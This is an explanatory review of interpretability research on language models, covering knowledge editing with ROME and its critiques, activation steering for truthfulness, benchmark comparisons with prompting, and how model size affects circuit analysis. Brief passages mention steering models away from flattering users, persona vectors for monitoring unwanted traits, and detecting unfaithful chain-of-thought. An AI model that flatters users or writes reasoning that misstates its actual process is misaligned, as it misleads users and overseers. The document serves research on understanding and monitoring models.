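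The tests with ROME may have left tracing little to explain. ROME's average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from the last layer. Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT and fine-tuning, and editing tasks such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, which left tracing much more to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

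The link was strongest when fine-tuning trained the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's embeddings. This task resembles causal tracing but has little practical use. Even on this task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by causal tracing.

Both premises are doubtful. Causal tracing restores activations, and an activation contains what earlier layers have already written. A strong effect therefore shows that information about the fact passes through that point, but not which weights supplied it. The best place to edit also need not be where the fact is stored, because contributions from different layers add up in the residual stream. If several layers together add 3 to the score for "Paris", an edit that makes another layer subtract 5 changes the answer but leaves the stored fact in place.

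Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact. The conjecture fits the finding that edits work almost anywhere, but it also means a trace helps little in choosing among those layers.

Tracing may still be useful for coarser choices, such as which token to target. Hase and colleagues accept that it helped reveal the role of MLP layers at the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average at that token than at others. They did not test whether traces of individual facts predict the best token. Their results cover only short English prompts and two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, so they may not hold for larger models or other kinds of knowledge.

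### Editing as a test of explanations

Luo and Specia suggest evaluating explanations indirectly by how well editing methods perform, because methods that first locate a fact "heavily rely on interpretation accuracy". Hase and colleagues' results contradict this for ROME. If we treat its scores as success rates, an edit succeeds 99 per cent of the time at layer 6 and more than 96 per cent at most other layers. A success at layer 6 would then raise the probability that the fact was stored there from 50 per cent to at most 51.

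In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found the same problem with a different kind of edit. They tested Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, on questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. Following earlier work, they used probes to select the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to these heads made the model's answers more truthful, and doing the same to random heads worked much worse. This looked like good evidence that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

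But the fixed vectors came from the same activation statistics used to choose the heads, which gave the selected heads an advantage. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Trained edits at the selected heads worked about as well as fine-tuning the attention output weights throughout the model, but edits at random sets of 16 heads often worked just as well. They also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of these edits were as effective, although none of the five heads had stood out in the probing.

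This experiment concerned truthfulness rather than individual facts, but the same objection can be made to ROME. Its second step searches for any vector that produces "Rome", whether or not the model would normally represent a tower in Rome that way. A powerful enough search can succeed in a part of the model that had nothing to do with the original behaviour.

A successful edit is good evidence that the chosen weights can control the answer, but poor evidence that the model stored the original fact there. To show that the fact was stored there, researchers need to give edits elsewhere the same amount of optimisation and show that they do worse. A failed edit is also hard to interpret. The knowledge-neuron method did badly on GPT-2 XL, but ROME succeeded by changing the same kind of weights, so the problem may be the editing method rather than the idea that MLP layers store facts.

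### Implications left unchanged

An edit can change the model's answer to one prompt and still leave the model inconsistent. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy, and should no longer say that visitors to Paris can climb it. Researchers call such consequences ripple effects. ROME's search for v* does not enforce them, since it optimises only for the new answer to one prompt. Efficacy, generalisation and locality do not measure them, so some researchers add a fourth property, portability, which is whether the model can reason with the new fact.

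Meng and colleagues report that a statement and its reversal, such as "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", need separate edits. This is because the update takes full effect only when the activations match k*, which ROME computed at the end of the subject's name. In the reversed sentence, the model has to produce that name without having read it.

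An edit sometimes spreads to other facts, but not reliably. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he "was known for inventing the first vaccine". The claim suits the new profession, but nothing in the edit supports it. Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will generate plausible new claims that are probably false.

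### Realistic answers

Most editing scores come from tests that are easier than ordinary use. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 19,249 questions from existing question-answering tests, used editing methods to correct a model's wrong answers, and scored the edited models in two ways. The table shows how often Llama-2-7b-chat gave the corrected answer after a single edit. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, while WISE and GRACE add new components and leave the original weights unchanged.

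| Method | Usual editing test (%) | Realistic test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0 | 61.1 |
| ROME | 95.5 | 58.5 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 | 55.2 |
| MEND | 94.2 | 33.3 |
| WISE | 99.8 | 21.6 |
| GRACE | 98.3 | 1.2 |

The average on the realistic test was 38.5 per cent. Scores also fell sharply on the older datasets, so the new questions were not the main reason for the low average. Across three models, the average on ZsRE dropped from 95.6 to 43.8 per cent when Yang and colleagues changed only the method of testing.

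Two features of the usual test inflated scores most. One is teacher forcing, which gives the model all the correct preceding tokens before it predicts each token of the answer. If the right answer is "Horacio Coppola", split into four tokens, and the model gets only the first one wrong, it scores 75 per cent, although on its own it would have started writing a different name. The other is that the test cuts the output to the length of the correct answer. If a model writes "Rome, or rather Paris", only "Rome" counts. This particularly favoured GRACE and WISE, whose edited models often gave the right answer and then continued with wrong information.

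The wording around a question also affects an editing method's score. On Llama-3-8b, adding context such as task instructions, with the rest of the usual test unchanged, lowered GRACE's score from 99.8 to 41.2 per cent. ROME's fell only from 98.5 to 93.0 per cent.

ROME still outperforms older editors such as MEND in these results, at least on Llama-2. But the results show that near-perfect scores were a poor guide to how often a user would get the corrected answer. They also weaken the case for locating facts before editing, since FT-M did slightly better than ROME on two of the three models.

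### Many edits and attempts at repair

In practice, developers would have to correct a model repeatedly. When Yang and colleagues made edits one after another, average success fell to about 10 per cent after only 1,000 edits. They also cite studies in which editing damaged a model's performance on other tasks in ways that the usual locality tests are too narrow to detect.

One possible reason, based on ROME's formula, is that each edit slightly changes the output for other keys, including those of earlier edits. Suppose that each of 1,000 later edits shifts the output for the Eiffel Tower by 1 per cent of the size of a typical edit. Together, the shifts would come to about 32 per cent of a typical edit if they pointed in unrelated directions (√1,000 × 1 per cent), and ten times the size of a typical edit if they all pointed the same way. The matrix C does little to prevent this, because it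 is computed from Wikipedia text and does not include the keys of earlier edits.

AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues published in 2025, addresses this interference. ROME keeps changes to other outputs small, while AlphaEdit restricts the update to directions in which the preserved keys have almost no component. In the invented layer, preserving the Louvre requires keeping the general neuron's weight at 2. The edited weights are then (2, −4), which give −2 for the Eiffel Tower and leave the Louvre at exactly 2. AlphaEdit also includes a term that protects earlier edits.

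This is a well-motivated fix for interference, but it depends on having enough unused directions. If two subjects produce almost the same activations, no update can change one and leave the other alone. Protecting unrelated facts also doesn't make the model draw the right conclusions from a new one. Yang and colleagues' comparison of six methods does not include AlphaEdit, so it doesn't show how AlphaEdit would do on the realistic test.

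Other recent methods edit different parts of the model. Orgad and colleagues cite two from 2025 that use sparse autoencoders, but in 2026 they still describe targeted changes to a model's components as "not yet fully practical".

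## Steering a model through its activations

Steering leaves a model's weights alone and changes its activations while it runs, usually by adding a vector v to an activation h:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the change, and a negative α reverses its direction. Developers can therefore adjust the effect for each reply or switch it off.

### Choosing a vector

Researchers commonly obtain v in one of three ways.

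| Source | The vector v | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The probe's weights | Labelled examples |
| Difference of means | Average activation on texts that show a behaviour, minus the average on texts that do not | Labelled examples |
| Sparse autoencoder | The direction of one feature | A trained dictionary and a correct label for the feature |

A probe and a difference of means can give very different vectors, even on the same examples. If the two groups of activations have averages m(1) and m(2) and the same covariance matrix C, the best linear probe points along

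v = C⁻¹ (m(1) − m(2))

Suppose an activation consists of two uncorrelated numbers. The first differs by 1 on average between honest and dishonest replies and has a variance of 0.25, while the second differs by 3 and has a variance of 9. The difference of means is (1, 3), but the probe's direction is (4, 0.33) because the first number is less noisy and so more useful for telling the groups apart. If later layers use only the second number, adding the probe's direction will barely affect the reply.

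Part of the effect of v is easy to calculate. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so v also reaches the final vector directly. Ignoring normalisation, this changes the logit of token t by

α v · w(t)

where w(t) is the token's vector in the unembedding matrix. In the invented example with logits of 6 for "Paris" and 3 for "Rome", let v have a dot product of −0.25 with "Paris" and 0.5 with "Rome". At α = 4, both logits are 5, and any larger α makes "Rome" more likely.

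Later attention heads and MLP layers also receive h′, and they can amplify the change, cancel it or turn it into something else. For small α, the total change is about α (Jv) · w(t), where J contains the derivatives of the final vector with respect to h. For large α, this estimate fails because different neurons become active and attention weights shift. Strong steering can also overwhelm the prompt's influence, because normalisation rescales the whole vector. If h has length 10 and v has length 1 at a right angle to it, rescaling h′ to length 10 shrinks the original content to 71 per cent of its length at α = 10 and to 10 per cent at α = 100.

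### Inference-time intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used steering to make models more truthful. They worked with the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA*, which Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote so that some people would answer them falsely because of a misconception. The best model in the original *TruthfulQA* tests was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for people.

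On these questions, probes could tell true answers from false ones about 40 percentage points more often than LLaMA-7B wrote true answers. Li and colleagues took this gap as a sign that the model has information it does not use. However, the two figures measure different tasks, and recognising a true answer may be easier than writing one. Li and colleagues' method has three steps.

1. They combined each question with true and false reference answers, which gave 5,918 pairs, and saved the output of every attention head at the last token.
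2. They trained a probe for each head on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3 per cent.
3. They selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted the output of each one whenever the model predicted a token.

The shift is

new head output = head output + α σ θ

Here θ is the direction from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ, and α was 15. Because the shift is the same for every input, one can also add it permanently to the layer's constant terms, which makes steering with a fixed vector a small weight edit.

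Two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative, so the main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. The table shows results for LLaMA-7B when each method could use 5 per cent of the questions.

| Method | True × informative (%) | True (%) | Loss on web text |
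|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 30.5 | 31.6 | 2.16 |
| Fine-tuning | 36.1 | 47.1 | 2.10 |
| Steering | 43.5 | 49.1 | 2.48 |
| Example answers in the prompt | 49.5 | 49.5 | Not given |
| Example answers and steering | 51.4 | 53.5 | Not given |

Steering beat fine-tuning but not a prompt with example answers, and adding steering to that prompt gained only two points. Steering helped more with models already trained to follow instructions, raising the main score from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent for Alpaca and from 51.5 to 74.0 per cent for Vicuna.

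Steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. The losses in the table correspond to perplexities of about 8.7 before steering and 11.9 after. Vicuna's perplexity rose from about 14 to 29, and its share of informative answers fell from about 93 to 84 per cent. Li and colleagues found that steering beyond a certain strength lowers the main score, because the model increasingly answers "I have no comment".

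### What the truthfulness score measures

Multiplying average truthfulness by average informativeness can give a model a positive score even if none of its answers is both true and informative. For example, a model that wrote informative falsehoods for half the questions and "I have no comment" for the other half would score 25 per cent. The automatic judge is a smaller problem. Its judgements of truth matched human ones in 90 to 96 per cent of cases for models it was not trained on, according to *TruthfulQA* (2021), and Li and colleagues found that it slightly overestimated LLaMA-7B's truthfulness.

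True and false reference answers also differ in style. *Judging by the Cover*, a 2026 audit, found that 25 per cent of the true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6 per cent of the false ones. A simple classifier using six such features, without access to the questions, identified true answers with 68.9 per cent accuracy, where chance is 50. The "truthful" direction may therefore partly represent hedging and contradiction. Style probably does not explain everything, because the best head's probe was considerably more accurate, but the two accuracy figures come from different selections of answers.

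Li and colleagues' multiple-choice results, which measure whether the model assigns a higher probability to the true answer than to the false ones, give another reason for caution. In the comparison above, steering raised this accuracy only from 25.7 to 25.9 per cent, so it changed what the model wrote much more than how it ranked the reference answers. Multiple-choice versions of the test are also flawed. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a decision tree could reach 79.6 per cent without seeing the question. This flaw matters mainly when a model sees all the options at once, which it did not in Li and colleagues' test. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, by the benchmark's creators, reports that models score similarly on a corrected version, so past results are probably valid.

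They also note that the most capable models now tend to score highest, whereas in 2021 the largest models were generally the least truthful. A high score today therefore reflects knowledge as well as truthfulness.

Results on other tests are the best evidence that the steering vectors capture more than the style of one benchmark. With the same vectors and settings, LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 46.6 to 51.3 per cent on Natural Questions, from 89.6 to 91.1 on TriviaQA and from 35.7 to 40.2 on the exam questions of MMLU. These gains are modest, and GPT-4 wrote the false answers for the first two tests, which may have introduced new differences in style.

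### Contrast pairs, concepts and bias neurons

A simpler method, activation addition, computes v from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Rimsky and colleagues used hundreds of pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), which makes v less noisy. The two prompts in each pair contain the same question and the same two options, and differ only in which option is chosen. If the goal is to steer a model away from flattery, for example, one option might agree with a user's mistaken opinion and the other might correct it. The vector v is the average difference between the two prompts' activations at the chosen letter, "A" or "B". Randomising which letter stands for the flattering option keeps v from representing the letter itself. Rimsky and colleagues then add v at every position after the prompt.

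This was part of a broader programme that Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named in *Representation Engineering* and applied to honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. They study patterns across populations of neurons instead of starting from single components. A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), divides the work into reading, which finds the direction for a concept from contrasting inputs, and control, which changes activations along that direction.

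Other researchers have used single neurons to reduce social bias. *The Devil is in the Neurons* (2024) introduces integrated gap gradients, an adaptation of integrated gradients. For a sentence that could refer to either of two groups, the gap g is the difference between the logits of the words for those groups. The score of a neuron with activation a is

score = ∫ ∂g/∂s ds, for s from 0 to a

*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure in which researchers score each neuron by raising its activation in small steps, adding up the gradients, and combining the results over many prompts. They then set the highest-scoring neurons to zero. Setting a neuron with activation a to zero is also a form of steering, in which v is the neuron's output vector and α is −a.

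If the other neurons in the layer stay fixed, the integral equals the gap with the neuron minus the gap without it. For example, if the gap is 1.2 normally and 0.4 with the neuron off, the score is 0.8. Switching off a selected neuron is therefore almost certain to shrink the gap on the prompts used for selection, at least when neurons are switched off one at a time, so a smaller gap there is weak evidence that the neuron specialises in bias. Testing the change on new prompts and unrelated tasks is more informative, because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Luo and Specia value the method because it requires no new training data and avoids the risk that fine-tuning makes a model forget other things. *The Devil is in the Neurons* reports that the method reduces bias, but acknowledges that setting activations to zero is crude.

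### Does a successful vector reveal a representation?

Adding v can produce a behaviour even if v is not how the model represents that behaviour, because v can affect the logits directly. For example, adding a large enough multiple of w("Rome") to the final vector makes a model answer "Rome" to any prompt, but this is not evidence of how the model represents the location of the Eiffel Tower.

The strength of the intervention matters too. Li and colleagues shifted each selected head by 15 standard deviations. In the head with the best probe, activations for true and false answers overlapped heavily, so a shift of this size moves them far beyond both groups. The model's response to activations it never normally produces is weak evidence about its normal computation.

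In their comparison of directions, the probe's weights best separated true from false answers but were only slightly better for steering than a random direction. With the strength tuned separately for each direction, the main score was 42.3 per cent for the difference of means, 34.8 for the probe's weights and 31.2 for a random direction, compared with 30.5 without steering. Wang and Veitch tested the same kind of intervention and found that trained edits at random heads often work as well as edits at the selected ones.

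Better evidence comes from changes that keep activations within their normal range, such as swapping the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the Jacobian lens experiments. Removing the steering vector v from ordinary runs should also weaken the behaviour.

### Inputs that respond in the opposite way

Steering can improve replies on average while making many of them worse. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues applied contrastive activation addition to 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, using Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. At seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, they measured the logit of the option that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other option. Steerability is the slope of the best-fitting line when this difference is plotted against steering strength. If the difference rises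 steadily from −1 at a strength of −1 to 3 at a strength of 1, steerability is 2. A negative slope means steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several almost half the inputs had negative slopes. For some behaviours, the typical slope was close to zero.

Part of the variation was unrelated to the behaviour. The models were easier to steer towards "A" than "B" on some datasets and the reverse on others, and generally easier to steer towards "Yes" than "No". The researchers had already balanced the letters and words in the data used to compute v, so balancing does not solve the problem. On many datasets, much of the variation remained unexplained.

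Tan and colleagues also computed vectors with one prompt and tested them with others, such as prompts with an added instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. Vectors that worked well with the original prompt usually still worked, though less well on average, especially in Qwen. They transferred best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback because people mostly want to steer models towards things they would not otherwise do.

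Researchers may be able to predict which steering vectors will be reliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works better when the activation differences within individual pairs point in similar directions and when the two groups of activations are clearly separated. For example, if two pairs have differences of (1, 3) and (1, −3), their average is (1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 to either. Adding the average to an input from either pair therefore moves its activations in a quite different direction from that pair's own difference.

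### Comparing steering with prompting

Prompting and fine-tuning are the obvious alternatives to steering, but few studies had compared the three on a large scale. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them for 500 concepts on two open models from 2024, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from labels for sparse features, and GPT-4o mini wrote training examples of each.

A language model gave each steered reply three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but any zero gives 0, so forcing the concept into an irrelevant reply doesn't raise a method's score. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength for each concept on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

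AxBench also tests whether a method can detect texts that contain the concept. The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The table gives averages over both models and two layers in each.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning with LoReFT | 0.741 | Not tested |
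| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Probe weights | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting did best, and its lead was greater on the larger model. Its average score was about 0.71 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while steering with the difference of means scored about 0.24 on both. Increasing the steering strength does not close the gap. With every steering method, it made replies follow the instruction less well, and in the earlier layers it eventually made the concept itself less present.

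The detection scores confirm that a direction that detects a concept well can be poor at steering the model towards it. Probe weights were among the best at detection but among the worst at steering. Choosing sparse features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but not steering.

These results do not mean that changing activations is inherently worse than fine-tuning, because LoReFT, which came second, also trains changes to activations, although Wu and colleagues count it as fine-tuning. The weaker methods choose v without optimising its effect on the model's output. Such optimisation is not always enough, since one vector trained purely for its effect scored only 0.026.

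### Closing the gap

Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, trains a single vector both to detect a concept and to make the model write about it. At the earlier layer of Gemma-2-2B, it scored 0.633, fairly close to the 0.698 for prompting, but on Gemma-2-9B it was far behind. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it needs labelled examples of every concept.

Poor labels may have disadvantaged sparse features. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels often describe single words and miss more abstract concepts. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure and came close to LoRA's reference performance on AxBench. This is good evidence that the original test underestimated sparse features. But LoRA scored well below prompting in that test, and a supervised procedure loses some of the advantage of learning features without labels.

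Orgad and colleagues' checklist for useful interpretability research includes outperforming prompting and fine-tuning. Steering that falls short of this can still be worthwhile, since it takes up no space in the prompt and its strength can be adjusted. The vectors can also be useful for monitoring a model without steering it.

Persona vectors, introduced in 2025, are an example. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that an automatic procedure starts from a description of a character trait in plain language, collects activations with and without the trait, and takes the difference of means. Subtracting the vector can suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced by accident. To monitor the trait instead, developers compute

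trait score = h · v / |v|

and watch for a rise, which leaves the model's output unchanged. They could score training examples in the same way, to find those likely to teach an unwanted trait before using them.

AxBench suggests that a difference of means is well suited to monitoring, since it scored 0.942 on detection. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 on the same texts. Persona vectors add much to monitoring only if they detect traits that are not already obvious from the words, or detect them before the model has written anything.

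## What model size changes

The name circuit was found in GPT-2 Small, which is far smaller than the models most people now use. Researchers often say that large models are harder to explain, but that can mean several things. The methods may need too much computation. Large models may compensate for damage or contain many redundant parts. Findings from small models may not apply to large ones, and people may be unable to read the results or get access to the weights. Some of these problems have little to do with size, and in a few respects larger models seem easier to explain.

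### What the methods cost

The table gives the cost of three methods for an invented model with 80 layers and activation vectors of 8,192 numbers.

| Method | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values for a prompt of 100 tokens | 2¹⁰⁰ sets of tokens | About 1.3 × 10³⁰ runs |
| Causal tracing of one such prompt with 10 samples of noise | 80 × 100 × 10 | 80,000 runs |
| Sparse autoencoder with 16 million features at one layer | 2 × 16 million × 8,192 | About 262 billion weights |

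The number of runs needed to compute exact Shapley values grows exponentially with the length of the prompt. A larger model makes each run slower but doesn't require more runs. In practice, researchers average each token's contribution over a random sample of orderings. For a prompt of about 100 tokens, 1,000 orderings take about 100,000 runs. If a token's contribution to the probability varies between orderings with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of its average is about 0.006, and halving that error takes four times as many runs. Sampling can therefore find the most important tokens, but it can't reliably rank tokens with nearly equal scores.

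Causal tracing takes longer on larger models, because each layer adds places to test. If each run took a tenth of a second, one trace would take over two hours, and tracing 1,000 facts, as Meng and colleagues did, would take about three months.

Gradients avoid most of these runs. Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, studied OPT-66B, an open model with 66 billion parameters and 64 layers. They could afford to remove each of the 64 MLP layers in turn, but not each of the 4,608 attention heads, on all 14 of their tasks. They estimated the importance of a head with output A from the gradient of the loss L:

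importance = average of |A · ∂L/∂A|

One forward and one backward pass per example give scores for all heads. Like attribution patching, this estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly as the head's output shrinks to zero. Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so a head that makes the answer worse can score as high as one that improves it.

The autoencoder in the table has about four times as many weights as OPT-66B. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers train these dictionaries separately for each layer, so covering all 80 layers at this size would take about 21 trillion weights. Using the dictionaries to build an attribution graph takes further computation, which grows in proportion to the number of layers, the size of the dictionary and the length of the prompt, according to *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026). In *Circuit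 Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), one graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on a single H100, a processor common in data centres.

### Damage that the model repairs

Wang and colleagues suggested that training with dropout enabled GPT-2 Small to make up for missing heads in the name circuit. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reported similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout.

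McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on a different prompt, using 1,209 factual prompts. They then compared the contribution the layer had lost with the drop in the final logit. When they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, a response they named after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle of the model, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. If a layer there supplied 2 points of the logit for "Paris", replacing its output would lower the logit by only about 0.6.

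Self-repair also occurs in smaller models. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes and ran the models on ordinary text. Later components often made up for part of the removed head's contribution, but the amount varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded what was lost. Some repair occurred even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, although no attention or MLP layer follows them.

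In that case, the cause is the final normalisation, which scales up the remaining contributions. If the logit is 15 and the head contributed 0.5, removing the head leaves 14.5. Scaling that up by 2 per cent gives 14.79, so the logit falls by only 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for possibly 30 per cent of self-repair.

If self-repair grew with size, removing components would tell researchers less and less about larger models. On the name task, the opposite happens. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed the heads that copy the right name in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They split the result into parts:

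loss at the output = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution of the removed heads. R is the reduction in suppression by copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of the name they attend to. B is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and N is the effect of normalisation. To compare the models fairly, the researchers estimated how each would respond to the same direct loss of 0.5 logits.

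| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Repair by the rest of the model | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Loss at the output | −0.05 | 0.38 |
| Suppression in a normal run | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The smallest model ended slightly better than it started, while most of the damage remained in the largest. Part of the reason is that the small model normally suppresses the right name much more strongly (last row), so it has more suppression to release when the name's score falls. Its other attention heads also responded more. In a separate test, they offset about 80 per cent of the damage that remained after this release, compared with 9 per cent in the largest model.

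Repair also occurs when heads are degraded rather than deleted. When Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M at very low precision, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. They found the same trend with size in the OPT models. Their results cover one task, and the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model repaired a good deal on factual prompts, so larger models may still repair well on other tasks.

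### Spare parts in OPT-66B

Bansal and colleagues tested how much of OPT-66B is needed for 14 tasks. They removed attention heads 10 per cent at a time, starting with the least important, and average accuracy hardly changed until about 70 per cent were gone. With no examples in the prompt, they could remove only about 20 per cent of the MLP layers before accuracy fell. Removing 70 per cent of the heads and 20 per cent of the MLP layers together lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points.

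In OPT-66B, the heads that mattered for one task also tended to matter for others. Of the top 30 per cent of heads for a reading task, 71 per cent were also in the top 30 per cent for a second task, and 76 per cent were in the top 30 per cent for a third. Unrelated rankings would overlap by about 30 per cent. The overlap should make the model easier to explain, because researchers can ignore many heads and reuse what they learn about the rest. However, 30 per cent of its heads is still about 1,380, compared with 144 heads in all of GPT-2 Small.

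A head that isn't needed for these tasks may be essential for something else, such as writing in a rare language. The study also covers only one model, so it doesn't show that redundancy increases with size. Bansal and colleagues suggest that large models of the time may have been undertrained for learning from examples in the prompt. If so, better-trained models might have fewer redundant heads.

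### From small models to large ones

Some behaviours only exist in large models. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) examines how the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. This model chose the right letter 68 per cent of the time on a broad exam. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26 per cent, about as good as guessing, so studying it could not have explained the larger model's skill.

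Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each. The researchers calculated how much each component directly raised the logit of the right letter, using a single run per prompt. Thirty-two heads and 13 MLP layers supplied 80 per cent of the total positive contribution. When the researchers transferred the outputs of all 45 components from one question to another, the model mostly gave the answer to the first question. Some of the heads attended from the last token to the right letter and copied it, much as the name movers copy "Mary".

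These direct contributions take little compute to calculate, but they only roughly predicted what happened when the researchers patched the components one at a time. The two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller total effects. One head in layer 24 had a large total effect, mainly because it gives the letter-copying heads information about the right answer.

Finding the heads was easier than working out what they compute. Three dimensions were enough to capture where the letter-copying heads attend on ordinary questions, and the researchers guessed that these dimensions represent an option's place in the list, such as "second item". If so, they should work just as well when random letters replace A to D, but they recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The dimensions must therefore partly represent the letters themselves. The methods worked on a model about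 600 times as large as GPT-2 Small, but they only partly explained even this simple skill.

Later work on commercial models has also had mixed results. Attribution graphs clarified some of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers, such as "Austin", but not most of them. Haiku's dictionary had three times as many features as the one for an 18-layer research model, but nearly twice the reconstruction error. This suggests that larger models need much larger dictionaries, though the two models may differ in ways other than size.

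A finding may also fail to carry over because the models belong to different families. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous one wrote. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2. If both outputs have the same length, the second layer cancels about a fifth of the first layer's contribution. The pattern appears in models of different sizes within these families, but not in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models.

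GPT-2 is therefore a poor guide to newer models in this respect. In models with this pattern, a sparse feature found at one layer may be partly gone by the next. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why features often have vague labels and why steering with them requires such large changes. This is plausible, but other causes, such as poor dictionaries, could also explain both problems.

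### Mixtures of experts and closed weights

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which further complicates explanation. In these models, a layer contains several alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and a small network called a router sends each token to the few experts with the highest scores. This saves computation but makes the model's behaviour change abruptly.

Suppose two experts score 2.1 and 2.0 and the router picks only the first. A gradient describes the effect of changes too small to alter that choice, so it contains no information about what the second expert would have added, even though a small change in the scores would select it. Activation patching can switch experts, but the result is then harder to interpret. Restoring one vector may send the token to different experts in later layers, so the measured effect combines the restored information with the output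 of experts that were not used in the original run. To separate the two, researchers can hold the router's choices fixed in one run and let them change in another.

Gradients, probes, activation patching and sparse autoencoders all require access to a model's internals, which outside researchers often don't have. Bansal and colleagues chose OPT-66B because it was the largest publicly available model of its type at the time. Google DeepMind and Anthropic ran experiments on their own models, Chinchilla and Claude. With a closed model, other researchers can change the prompt and study the replies, but they can't check what the developer reports about its internals. This obstacle comes from a company's decision to keep a model closed, whatever its size. Anyone with enough computing power can study even the largest open model.

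### Too much to read

Even with full access, people have limited time. Labelling 16 million features at one minute each would take one person about 150 working years. An attribution graph explains the prediction of only one token, so at 20 minutes per graph, a reply of 1,000 tokens would take two weeks of computing, plus the time needed to read the graphs. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) therefore traces only selected tokens of the written reasoning and combines the results into a small graph for each sentence. This makes the work manageable, but it can miss an influence that acts through unselected tokens.

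Language models can do some of the work of reading attribution graphs. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave a language model the descriptions of the features in a graph and had it group related ones, which researchers had done by hand. On automated measures, its groups were as easy to interpret as human annotators' groups. For two-step questions about capitals, like the Dallas prompt, the model produced a group for the unstated middle step in 97 of 100 cases. Patel and colleagues then had it annotate 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia, and used another language model to pick out those worth a person's attention.

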